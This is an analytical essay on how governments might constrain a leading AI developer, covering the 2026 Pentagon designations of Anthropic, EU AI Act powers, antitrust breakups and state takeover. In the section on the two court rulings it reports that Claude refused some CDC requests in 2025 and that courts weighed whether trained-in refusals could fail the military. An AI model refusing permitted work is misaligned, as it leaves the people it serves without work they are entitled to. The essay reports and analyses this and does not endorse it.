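On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

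### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put national defence ahead of a company's other business. The government can require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing, and to fill that order before anyone else's. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the prison term could deter its executives.

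The Act might have forced Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov without its two contractual restrictions, but forcing it to train a different model would have been harder. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The department could have replied that a company cannot use its terms of sale to override the needs of national defence. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide the question.

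The Act is also poorly suited to making a developer stop, because its main purpose is to make companies produce. In principle, the government could use its allocation power to send scarce chips to other firms. That would slow Larkfield's future training but leave its existing models and data centres running.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Anthropic publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The talks continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here."

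On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described the migration as still under way on 11 September. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that about eight months after the designation, a spokesperson announced that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a narrower claim by Michael, who said in a television interview on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "sort of war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic had refused.

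TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, relaying a BBC investigation, gives a reason for the delay. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the platform the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon to organise intelligence. Analysts fed satellite images and drone footage through Maven to Claude and other language models, which helped them identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for commanders. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran a week before it announced the end. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said such tools are hard to remove once an organisation has built them into its systems.

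Litigation does not fully explain the overrun. A court blocked the government's measures on 26 March but left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Even with willing competitors, a large budget and a direct order from the president, the department took around eight months to replace one supplier.

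### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company challenged them in different courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
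| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In the first case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fall under section 3252, which deals with adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a national-security system.

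The department's account of the danger had changed during the case. At first Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't reach a deployed model, the department argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin observed that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that the government's record did not explain why those tests would fail. She also found it hard to reconcile the designation, which treated Anthropic as a danger, with Hegseth's other threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

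Judge Lin struck down the agencies' application of Trump's federal ban, Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, and the first designation. The Defense Department kept its right to buy from another supplier.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation on the merits. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the judges read that phrase broadly enough to include the way Anthropic trains Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says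 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

On this reading, it did not matter that Anthropic could not alter Claude after delivery, because Claude's training could by itself limit military operations. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also excused the department's failure to give the notice the law requires, calling it a harmless error.

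Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

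The two courts also drew different conclusions from Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail the military, as Steptoe explains. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The majority is right that refusals a model learns in training stay in its weights whatever the contract allows. But the CDC incident is little evidence of how a version built for national security would behave, and the department can test for such refusals, even if no test covers every order a commander might give.

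The majority's reading gives the government more power over suppliers in general. The National Law Review notes that this reading could extend a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers to domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. Any developer that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to drop such restrictions before anyone threatens it.

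Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The second designation stays in force until the court decides.

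### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The surviving designation bars Claude from work for the Department of War, including work by contractors, but does not apply to other federal agencies or to contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*), but no court has assessed that figure.

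The harm would have been greater if Hegseth's order to contractors had stayed in force. Before Lin suspended it in March, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A government can do far more damage by frightening a company's private customers than by cancelling its own orders. The pressure on private customers was also the part of the campaign with the least legal support.

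Anthropic kept both restrictions without losing its investors. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Parts of the government also kept seeking its technology. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its most capable cybersecurity model at the time, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic lost a customer because of the campaign, along with some of its influence over military decisions, which passed to other developers, but whatever capability lead it had did not depend on the Pentagon.

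### What can a state do from outside?

Anthropic is based in the United States, so any other government that orders it to stop must enforce the order without US police, and sometimes without US cooperation. The European Union has gone furthest in creating legal powers for this purpose, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

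Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk (broadly, one of large-scale harm across the EU). It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers have procedural rights, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. This is closer to the statutory process Anthropic asked for in June, though it will probably take more than a few hours.

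A provider that refuses access or ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million.

Suppose Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. The Commission can fine it at most three per cent of that, or €1.2 billion, which is 11 days of Larkfield's revenue. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

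The threat to Larkfield's sales is stronger. If European customers bring in €8 billion a year and Larkfield keeps 30% of that as profit, leaving the EU would cost it €2.4 billion every year, twice the maximum fine. It should therefore accept any European demand that costs it less than €2.4 billion a year. Better documentation or an extra safeguard would cost far less than that, but giving up its lead would cost more, because the lead also earns it money outside the EU.

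If Larkfield leaves, it still has €32 billion in revenue and its weights, researchers and data centres. The Commission can't send anyone to shut down that operation. European hospitals would lose the model, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate. The main harm to Larkfield's lead would come through the market. If a competitor picked up the €8 billion in European sales, it could spend some of that money on compute, which over several years might matter more than the fine.

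The AI Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. A developer that used its best model only to build the next one could therefore stay largely outside the Commission's authority.

Some states without a leading developer can still influence one because they host its suppliers. The Netherlands can refuse export licences for advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan could restrict exports of the most advanced chips. Such measures would limit how fast a developer can grow, but the chips it already has would keep working. They would also affect its competitors, which buy from the same suppliers, so they could slow the whole industry without changing how the companies rank.

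Washington's June directive cut off Anthropic's European customers in a single evening. The Commission can close the European market to an American developer, but it cannot stop the company from training its next model without persuading the US government to act.

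## Can a court break up a leading developer in time?

The June directive took two of Anthropic's models off the market but did not break up the company. US antitrust law allows a court to break up a company, but courts have rarely done so and have never done it quickly. A developer that leads only because its models are better has not broken antitrust law.

### What the government has to prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolisation. To win a case, the government must show that a company has monopoly power in a particular market and that it gained or kept that power by something other than competing well. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" is not monopolisation.

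Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield has 90% of the market because its model is six months ahead of anyone else's. It has a monopoly, but it has not committed monopolisation, so a court has nothing to remedy. The government would have a case if Larkfield had paid cloud companies not to host rival models, or bought chips it didn't need in order to keep them from competitors.

A company has monopoly power if it can profitably charge well above the competitive price. Direct proof is rare, so courts usually look for a large market share protected by barriers to entry. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in *FTC v. Meta*, Judge James Boasberg notes that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75% of its market, and that lower courts usually want at least 65 or 70%.

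By that standard, no developer has a monopoly over frontier models in general. Akimitsu's concentration index for their use is about 1,150. The index is the sum of squared market shares, so the largest firm's share can be at most √1,150 ≈ 34%. The answer is different for chatbots alone. In December 2024, OpenAI put its own share of the US chatbot market at about 85%. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and five competitors received just under 500 million combined, which makes ChatGPT's share about 71%. These figures are old, but they show why a case against OpenAI would begin with a long argument over whether chatbots are a separate market.

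The remedy then has to fit the offence. A court may reopen the market, take away what the company gained illegally and stop it from offending again. Since its 2001 Microsoft ruling, the D.C. Circuit has asked for clearer evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly before a court breaks up a company that did not grow by merger. If Larkfield would have dominated anyway, proof that its contracts were illegal will probably not be enough to break it up.

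### How six cases went

| Case | Filed | Liability | Trial court's remedy | Months from filing to remedy | Appeal and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Nov 1906 | Illegal, Nov 1909 | Breakup, Nov 1909 | 36 | Supreme Court upheld it in May 1911; 34 companies by December |
| AT&T | Nov 1974 | None, settled during trial | Agreed breakup, Aug 1982 | 93 | Supreme Court affirmed in Feb 1983; separation in Jan 1984 |
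| Microsoft | May 1998 | Illegal, Apr 2000 | Breakup, June 2000 | 25 | D.C. Circuit reversed the breakup in June 2001; conduct rules from Nov 2002 |
| Google search | Oct 2020 | Illegal, Aug 2024 | Conduct rules, Sept 2025 | 58 | Argument due in Jan 2027 |
| Google advertising technology | Jan 2023 | Illegal in two markets, Apr 2025 | Conduct rules, Sept 2026 | 43 | Google plans to appeal; final judgment still open |
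| *FTC v. Meta* | Dec 2020 | No monopoly, Nov 2025 | None | 59, to the ruling | Argument due in Jan 2027 |

Standard Oil is the only one of the six that a court broke up against its will. It was a holding company whose subsidiaries were already separate firms, so it could comply by handing their shares to its shareholders. AT&T agreed to its breakup. In the Microsoft case, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered a split only 25 months after the complaint, but the D.C. Circuit threw the order out, partly because he had held no hearing on the remedy. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has lost all three of its recent attempts to break up large technology companies.

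The search remedy took effect on 3 February 2026 but had changed little by the autumn. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google did not yet have to share data, because a technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which competitors qualify. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge said he was worried that the preparations were still taking too long (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the whole ruling, while the government has asked it to consider a stricter remedy. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the court will hear this appeal and the FTC's appeal against Meta in January.

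In the advertising case, the two sides were still working out the final judgment in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Amazon and Apple also face monopolisation suits, but neither trial is expected before 2027, according to Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale*.

### Why Google kept Chrome

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default. The government then asked him to order Google to sell its Chrome browser, whose default setting accounts for 20% of US searches. He refused in his September 2025 ruling on remedies (*Memorandum Opinion*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

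Mehta reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts. Google had also kept its monopoly by lawful means, including offering the best search results, and he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts to justify a sale. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the US market. Chrome also depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, so he expected the browser to get worse under a buyer. Even the government's economist thought a sale would move only 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

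Instead, he banned exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google must also share some search and user data with qualified competitors and sell them search results and adverts while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years.

Mehta did not cite AI among his reasons for letting Google keep Chrome, although news reports, including one by Outlook Business, say he refused the sale because of competition from generative AI. That competition did help persuade him to reject a proposal that might have mattered more, a ban on paying for default placement. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021. Mehta thought the case for a ban was sound, but feared that it would hurt phone makers, small browsers such as Firefox and, in the end, consumers. He was also more willing to allow the payments than he would have been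 a year earlier, because AI companies had since raised hundreds of billions of dollars and could challenge Google themselves. He is prepared to reconsider if competition does not recover.

The judge did not think AI had already restored competition. Microsoft had built AI into its Bing search engine, but as far as he knew, Bing had not gained any market share. He also worried that Google might extend its dominance to AI, so his ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini.

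The remedy against Google may benefit AI companies. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that the technical committee thinks Google can feasibly supply them with its search results. The committee would block "grounding", the use of search results to support a model's answers. Google wants the appeals court to exclude AI companies. If Google loses, an order against the dominant search company could strengthen OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot.

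A year after Mehta's ruling, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX, the exchange where publishers auction ad space. She had found that Google illegally tied AdX to its software for publishers. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* quotes her as calling structural remedies "neither realistic nor needed". Her order ends the tying, opens AdX to competing software and puts a monitor inside the company for six years. The government's own expert estimated that ending one set of pricing rules would cut AdX's fee from 20% to roughly 16.6%.

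Whether the Google remedies are enough is disputed. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that the two remedies together change very little. The European Commission believes that only selling part of Google's advertising services would fix the same conduct, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Google had offered to sell its ad exchange, AdX, to settle the European investigation. That makes it harder to believe that a sale is unrealistic, though Google maintains that the American proposal was different.

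### How the market changed during the Meta case

The FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which the agency had approved. It claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends, and that its only competitors in that market were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

By the trial in spring 2025, friends' content accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Short videos by strangers had taken over both apps. Boasberg therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, which left Meta with about 30% of the time people spent in the market. Without YouTube, Meta's share was 54%, down from 58% in 2022. Boasberg had not mentioned TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 rulings in the case.

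The FTC lost because Boasberg required proof that Meta has a monopoly now. Whether Meta had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp did not matter, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains. He based this rule largely on the statute that lets the FTC seek injunctions, which covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. On appeal, the FTC argues that he should have judged Meta's power as of the date it sued (Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026)). The Justice Department sued Google under a different statute, so the rule may not apply to the department's cases. But if the rule stands, a company that the FTC sues can benefit from delay, since a new competitor may emerge before the trial.

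### When rivals weaken the government's case

A government that has no second supplier finds it hard to act against a developer. The Google and Meta rulings show that courts are also less willing to step in while competitors seem to be catching up. The government is therefore in its best position when competition has clearly weakened but it can still do without the company, and in AI that period may be short.

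A leading developer could defend itself with the evidence Mehta heard about AI. Witnesses described new entrants, plentiful capital and companies that constantly overtake one another, and a Google executive testified that no model ever shows a significant lead. Epoch AI's record since 2024 would support their testimony. But such evidence is about the past and covers only models that outsiders can test.

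Courts nevertheless have good reasons for restraint. Judges are poor forecasters, and Mehta admits that he has no expertise in engineering AI. If a court had split up Meta in 2021, it would have disrupted apps that billions of people use, even though competition from TikTok was already solving the problem. Investors would also hesitate to spend billions on a frontier model if success alone could lead a court to break up the company. Above all, a mistaken breakup is hard to undo, while a court that starts with a mild remedy can impose a harsher one later. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, because competition had not returned ten years after the first judgment.

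I would find this argument persuasive for search and social media if the only harm from waiting were a few more years of high advertising prices.

The argument is weaker when a leading developer could gain a permanent lead over its rivals during a single case. Ten years of milder measures are acceptable only if the court can still act afterward.

### What fifteen doublings would mean

The search case took about 58 months from the complaint to the remedy opinion. If AI capability doubles every four months, as recent measurements suggest, a case of that length would contain

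58.4 / 4 ≈ 14.6 doublings.

The length of task a model can complete would grow by a factor of 2^14.6, or about 25,000. If models could do one-hour tasks when the government sued, then by the time of the remedy they would be able to do tasks that take a person twelve years of work. Extrapolating a trend that far ahead is unreliable. But even a much slower trend would make evidence about particular models obsolete before judgment, and an order that named particular products would be out of date when issued. Mehta faced a milder version of this problem. No witness at the 2023 trial called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing put it at the centre of the case.

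A court might still act in time despite this calculation, because doublings measure how fast models improve, and rivals' models improve too. A rival that stays three months behind throughout the case has the same relative disadvantage at the end as at the beginning. Some orders also remain useful as models improve. A ban on exclusive chip contracts works whichever model the chips are running, and the AT&T breakup was still worth carrying out after nine years because the company controlled most local telephone lines.

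A court can act in time only if the reversal time is shorter than the window for action. The figure of 58 months understates the reversal time, because Google's competitors were still waiting for the remedy six years after the complaint. A case that long would fit easily within a ten-year window, but if Larkfield will be out of reach after 36 months, the remedy would come at least three years too late.

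### Faster tools

A preliminary injunction can stop a company's conduct while the main case continues. The government generally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm no later order could repair. In October 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft in court of forcing computer makers to take its browser with Windows 95. The judge issued an injunction about seven weeks later, and an appeals court overturned it the following June.

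An injunction could keep Larkfield from enforcing an exclusive chip contract within weeks. It would do little about a lead Larkfield already has, because the company could keep training models while the case is pending.

Merger control can work earlier, because the Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government block a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, even if no company has a monopoly yet. Companies must report large deals in advance and then wait, normally 30 days, or longer if the agency asks for more information. Courts are also more willing to undo a merger than to divide a company that grew on its own.

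Merger control works only if officials recognise the danger at the time of the deal. The FTC cleared Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, as well as Google's purchase of DoubleClick, which brought Google the publisher software central to the advertising case. Merger control also does nothing about a developer that grows by building data centres. And a developer can absorb a competitor without buying it, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid to license its models.

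### Dividing Larkfield

Suppose the court splits Larkfield into two competing companies. Both can have a full copy of the weights, so each starts with the best model in the world. In this respect, an AI developer is easier to divide than Google, whose browser could hardly have run without the rest of the company.

The other assets are harder to divide. Each chip and each hospital contract can go to only one successor. Half of a data centre designed for one enormous training run may be worth less than half as much as the whole. The court can assign researchers to Lark or Field, but it cannot stop them from resigning and joining the other.

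This example assumes that research progress is proportional to compute. Before the split, Larkfield made 10 units of progress a month and its nearest rival made 6, so the gap grew by 4 units a month. The rival was 36 units behind, or six months at its own pace. If Lark and Field each get half of the chips, they each make 5 units a month, so the rival gains 1 unit a month on both and catches up after three years.

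Customers benefit sooner, because from the first day they can choose between two equally good suppliers. So can the tax office that used to depend on Larkfield. But if the rival had managed only 4 units a month, both successors would keep extending their lead over it, and the breakup would replace one dominant company with two.

One successor could also regain the whole lead. Suppose Lark ends up with 55% of the chips. It builds a slightly better model, earns more money and buys more chips the next year. If r is the ratio of Lark's compute to Field's, a simple way to describe this is

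next year's r = (this year's r)^k,

where k is how strongly an advantage in compute this year carries over into the next. The table gives Lark's share of the two companies' combined compute.

| Value of k | At the split | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 57% | 61% | 73% |

With k below 1, the successors become more equal. That could happen if ideas spread quickly between them, or if large customers chose to buy from both. With k above 1, a small advantage grows until Lark dominates. This is more likely if customers and researchers move to whichever company has the best model, or if automated research favors the company with more chips. A court could try to make the first split as even as possible, but k would probably matter more, and it depends on the market.

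Lark could also buy Field. In 2005 one of the regional telephone companies created by the AT&T breakup bought AT&T itself and took its name. Exxon and Mobil, both descendants of Standard Oil, merged in 1999. A breakup order would need to forbid such a purchase for as long as the danger lasted.

If Lark instead reached 73% by building better models, the government would have to bring a new case, with evidence of new exclusionary conduct, to get another breakup.

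## Can a government take over a leading developer?

A takeover keeps Larkfield whole and gives the government partial or full control of it, whereas a breakup leaves the successor companies privately owned. Officials don't have to prove that Larkfield broke any law, but in the United States they need a statute authorising the takeover and usually have to pay the owners.

### Degrees of control

A government can have much more or much less control over a company than its shareholding suggests. In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm bought just 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in Beijing, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors.

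The table orders the forms of takeover by how much a government could decide at Larkfield.

| Form | Existing example | What the government could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Minority shares | Intel | Little, beyond casting its votes if the shares carry any |
| Shares with special votes | U.S. Steel | Whether to veto certain decisions, such as a sale or a risky release |
| Supervised operation | Nuclear power plants | Whether a training run or release may go ahead, and with what safeguards |
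| Temporary administration | Silicon Valley Bank | Everything, for a limited time |
| Full ownership | Tennessee Valley Authority | Everything, indefinitely |

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government got a "golden share" that lets the president veto steps such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want golden shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is at risk. The government could use such a veto to stop Larkfield from releasing a model, but not to make it build one.

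Under supervised operation, the owners still hire the staff and keep the profits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants and can order a reactor to shut down. Inspectors with similar powers at Larkfield could oversee its internal research. The June directive against Anthropic did not apply to that company's internal research.

Temporary administration goes much further. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over the powers of its shareholders, directors and officers. It offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay, and within seventeen days it had sold most of the bank. The FDIC could move that fast because Congress had written the law decades earlier and the agency had already closed hundreds of banks. No such law exists for AI developers, and it would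 be harder to decide when one should apply, since a dominant developer may be in excellent financial health.

### What US law requires

In April 1952, with the Korean War under way and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and 55 days after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

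Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest with authority from Congress, uncertain where Congress had been silent, and least against Congress's wishes. A president who seized Larkfield without a new law would at best be in the second category. Larkfield's lawyers would point out that Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

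An older law, the Military Selective Service Act, still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. The act covers orders for "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that access to an AI model is one of those.

Congress can also act quickly when it is frightened. The Treasury asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks on 20 September 2008, and President George W. Bush signed the bill on 3 October. A takeover approved that quickly would fit easily within a 36-month window.

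### What would it cost?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally award fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking.

Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close on 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff with options. The higher figure is the better guess at the cost of taking over the whole company, because a government would have to settle those claims too. It is roughly a quarter of what the US federal government spends in a year. Governments worldwide have nationalised a total of half a trillion dollars in assets since 2020, according to research by Cornell professor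 Nicholas Mulder cited by Reuters.

The legal price could be far from $1.8 trillion in either direction, and the date alone could change it greatly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the value at the opening price that day, but a few weeks earlier some investors had considered $1.1 trillion fair. Anthropic and its founders had sold only 5 to 7% of the company's shares in the offering. A buyer normally pays more per share for control than for a small stake, so the owners would ask for a premium.

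Other rules favour the government. Courts base compensation on what the owner loses, so if Larkfield's model is worth more to the army than to any customer, the state need not pay the difference. Earlier regulation can also lower the price, which gives a government that plans to buy a reason to regulate harshly first. If Washington had lawfully barred Larkfield from selling its best model for two years, the shares would be cheaper, and a court might well refuse to make up the loss. But the court would value the shares as if news of the takeover itself had not lowered their price.

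The government might want only a copy of the weights. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so Larkfield would have a claim. Its loss could be small if the government kept the copy in a vault, and close to the value of the company if the government published it.

Whatever the price, a dispute over it need not delay officials. Owners can usually sue for compensation only after the taking.

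### The proposals of 2026

None of the plans politicians and developers discussed in 2026 would have the government pay full price for a leading developer. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that developers trained their models on everyone's books, songs and conversations, so everyone should share in the wealth and have a say in how companies use the technology. Under a bill he introduced on 18 June, companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in their own stock, giving a public fund half of each company. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, adds that a seven-member commission would vote the shares, and that companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, says it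 would also override company bylaws and the board or shareholder votes normally held before issuing new shares.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision by Larkfield's other shareholders but could not pass one that they all opposed. Sanders's plan would therefore work mainly as a veto, though a much broader one than a golden share provides.

*Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) quotes Sanders on the price: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for a taking but not for a tax, and companies would argue that a tax of half their stock is a taking.

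Sanders's office estimates that a 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion of shares would pay every American more than $1,000. If Anthropic paid all its shareholders 5% of $1.8 trillion, it would need $90 billion a year. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). For now, the fund would have to sell shares to make such payments. Once households relied on the payments, politicians would find it harder to vote for any measure that cut a developer's profits, because it would also cut the payments.

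The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. Democrats made large gains in November's midterm elections, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it.

Trump wants something much smaller than a takeover. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in developers and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Stakes of 1 to 5% had come up in discussions, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In a later interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalizing frontier developers but, when asked about shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, said he might take them (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*).

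OpenAI raised the subject before he did. NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched Trump the idea of handing over shares. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the 5% figure, which emerged in July. Altman told Sanders that he supported public shareholding but not a 50% stake. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* repeats a source's account that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration as of July.

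Trump cites Intel as his model. By late October the government's stake was worth around $41 billion, and Washington had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, many with legally untested structures (Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*). But the government paid for its Intel shares largely with grants it had already awarded the company but not yet paid out. Anthropic has just raised more than $107 billion from investors and doesn't need such subsidies. Washington's bargaining power over it comes from export rules, permits and electricity.

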